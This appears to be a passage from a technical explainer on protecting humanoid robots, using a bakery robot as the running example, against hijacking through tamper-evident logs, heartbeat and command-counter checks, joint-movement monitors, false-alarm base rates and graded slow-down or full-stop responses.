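The intruder could recalculate all of those too, so the robot should send its latest running hash to an outside computer, say every ten seconds. At 32 bytes each, that is only about 92 kilobytes per eight-hour shift. If hashes recalculated from the log no longer match those on the outside computer, somebody has changed the log. Neither the manufacturer nor the company operating the robot should own that computer, because either may want to hide a mistake.

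Hashing the log protects only what the robot recorded before the break-in. After that, an intruder can write false entries and calculate correct hashes for them. A small separate recorder at the motor drives, which the main computer can't change, would still show that a leg kicked even if the main log showed the robot standing still.

Anyone who reads a log detailed enough to explain a collision can also see which baker works slowly or who was talking to whom at 5:40. The bakery can reduce this intrusion by storing the text of an instruction instead of the voice recording, and people's positions instead of their faces. It can also require two people's approval before anyone opens the detailed record. No European retention rule explicitly requires a manufacturer to keep camera images for five years.

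The bakery can erase an entry containing personal data without breaking the chain, as long as it keeps the entry's hash, because the formula uses only the hashes. Someone could still easily recover a short instruction such as "follow Maria" by hashing likely sentences until one matched. The robot should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and erase that number together with the entry.

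### Noticing a hijacking while it happens

The simplest live check is a heartbeat, a short authenticated message that the operator's device sends at regular intervals. Under the Machinery Regulation, a lost connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, so the robot has to do something safe when the heartbeat stops. If the device sends ten messages a second and the radio loses 1% of them at random, a robot that reacts to three missing messages in a row will have a false alarm about once every 28 hours. Waiting for five makes false alarms very rare, but the robot then takes half a second to notice a real loss. Interference often comes in bursts, so a real robot would have more false alarms than random loss would cause.

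An intruder may leave the heartbeat alone and send extra commands. The intruder's device is easy to spot unless it has a copied key, which makes its tags valid. Even then, the command counter can expose it. Suppose a stranger sends the bakery robot command 2208 and the robot obeys. When the manager's tablet then sends a different command, also numbered 2208, the robot rejects it because that number has already been used. Two different commands with the same number and valid tags are strong evidence that a second device has the key.

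A monitor can also compare each command with the current task. A robot that carries trays of bread does not need to raise its foot to chest height or install software at 5 a.m. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the Machinery Regulation forbids actions beyond the "defined task and movement space", which requires someone to write down both. Comparing commands with the task would miss a forged command to carry a tray, because carrying trays is the robot's job.

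The last check compares the movement with the command. For each joint, the monitor calculates

r = |q − q̂|

where q is the measured angle and q̂ the angle it expected. Suppose the difference normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and the monitor raises an alarm above 1.5 degrees. Only 0.27% of normal readings exceed that, but 43 joints with 500 readings a second each would still produce about 58 false alarms per second. If the monitor waits for five high readings in a row from the same joint, it reacts after about ten milliseconds and, with independent errors, raises a false alarm about once in ten years. The errors on a real robot aren't independent. A heavy tray pulls the arm down in every reading, so the monitor has to know what the robot is carrying.

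This comparison can reveal a motor fault or an intruder who drives the joints directly, but not a forged command that the robot carries out perfectly.

Published tests give little evidence of how often such monitors would fail in daily use. Surve and colleagues found that researchers typically test sensor defences against one kind of attack at a time, not against coordinated attacks on several sensors. RoboGuard's 2.3% miss rate applies only to written plans and doesn't measure false alarms per hour.

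A manufacturer could measure a monitor's false-alarm and detection rates, though it would take time. It would have to run the monitor for about 3,000 hours without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur in no more than 0.1% of hours. It would also have to stage about 300 varied hijackings, and the monitor would have to catch every one, to show with the same confidence that it catches at least 99% of them.

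### Why the robot should slow down first

Suppose a monitor achieves exactly those rates, and hijackings occur once in 100,000 hours. In ten million hours of work there are 100 hijackings, and the monitor catches 99. It also raises a false alarm in about 10,000 of the other hours. The share of alarms that are real is

99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

The monitor is accurate, but hijackings are so rare that false alarms greatly outnumber them. In a year, a company with 500 robots, each working 2,000 hours, would have about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones.

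If the robot stopped fully at every alarm, those 1,000 stops could injure more people than the hijackings, because a humanoid may fall as it stops. In an example with invented figures, a full stop always ends the hijacking but injures somebody 0.5% of the time. A hijacked robot injures somebody in 20% of cases if it carries on, and in 4% if it slows down and steps back. Slowing down and stepping back also adds a 0.01% risk of injury, for example because someone is standing behind the robot. The best response therefore depends on how strong the evidence of a hijacking is.

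| Chance that the alarm is real | Injury risk if the robot carries on | If it slows down and steps back | If it makes a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.50% |
| 12% | 2.4% | 0.49% | 0.50% |
| 50% | 10% | 2.0% | 0.50% |

At 1%, slowing down and stepping back is ten times safer than a full stop, but above about 12% the full stop is safer. The robot should step back only if its sensors show free space behind it, and otherwise just slow down. Separate hardware has to enforce the lower speed, as with any speed limit meant to hold after an intrusion.

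Slowing down also gives the robot time to look for a second sign. Suppose two different commands with the same number turn up in 90% of hijackings and in 1% of false alarms. About 89 of the 99 real alarms would have this second sign, and so would 100 of the 10,000 false ones. When both signs appear, the chance of a hijacking is therefore 89 in 189, or 47%, which justifies a full stop.

A full stop is justified without any such calculation if the robot speeds up after the monitor has sent a command to slow down, or if its arm is already moving towards somebody's head, because waiting for more evidence is too dangerous. A full stop is also justified when a person presses the stop button. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", so the manufacturer still has to plan how the robot will come to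 rest.

The right response to an alarm can also change suddenly. If someone publishes a new attack and hijackings become a hundred times more common, about half of all alarms will be real, even though the monitor is the same. Until a fix is available, the owner should either switch the robot off or set it to stop completely at the first alarm.
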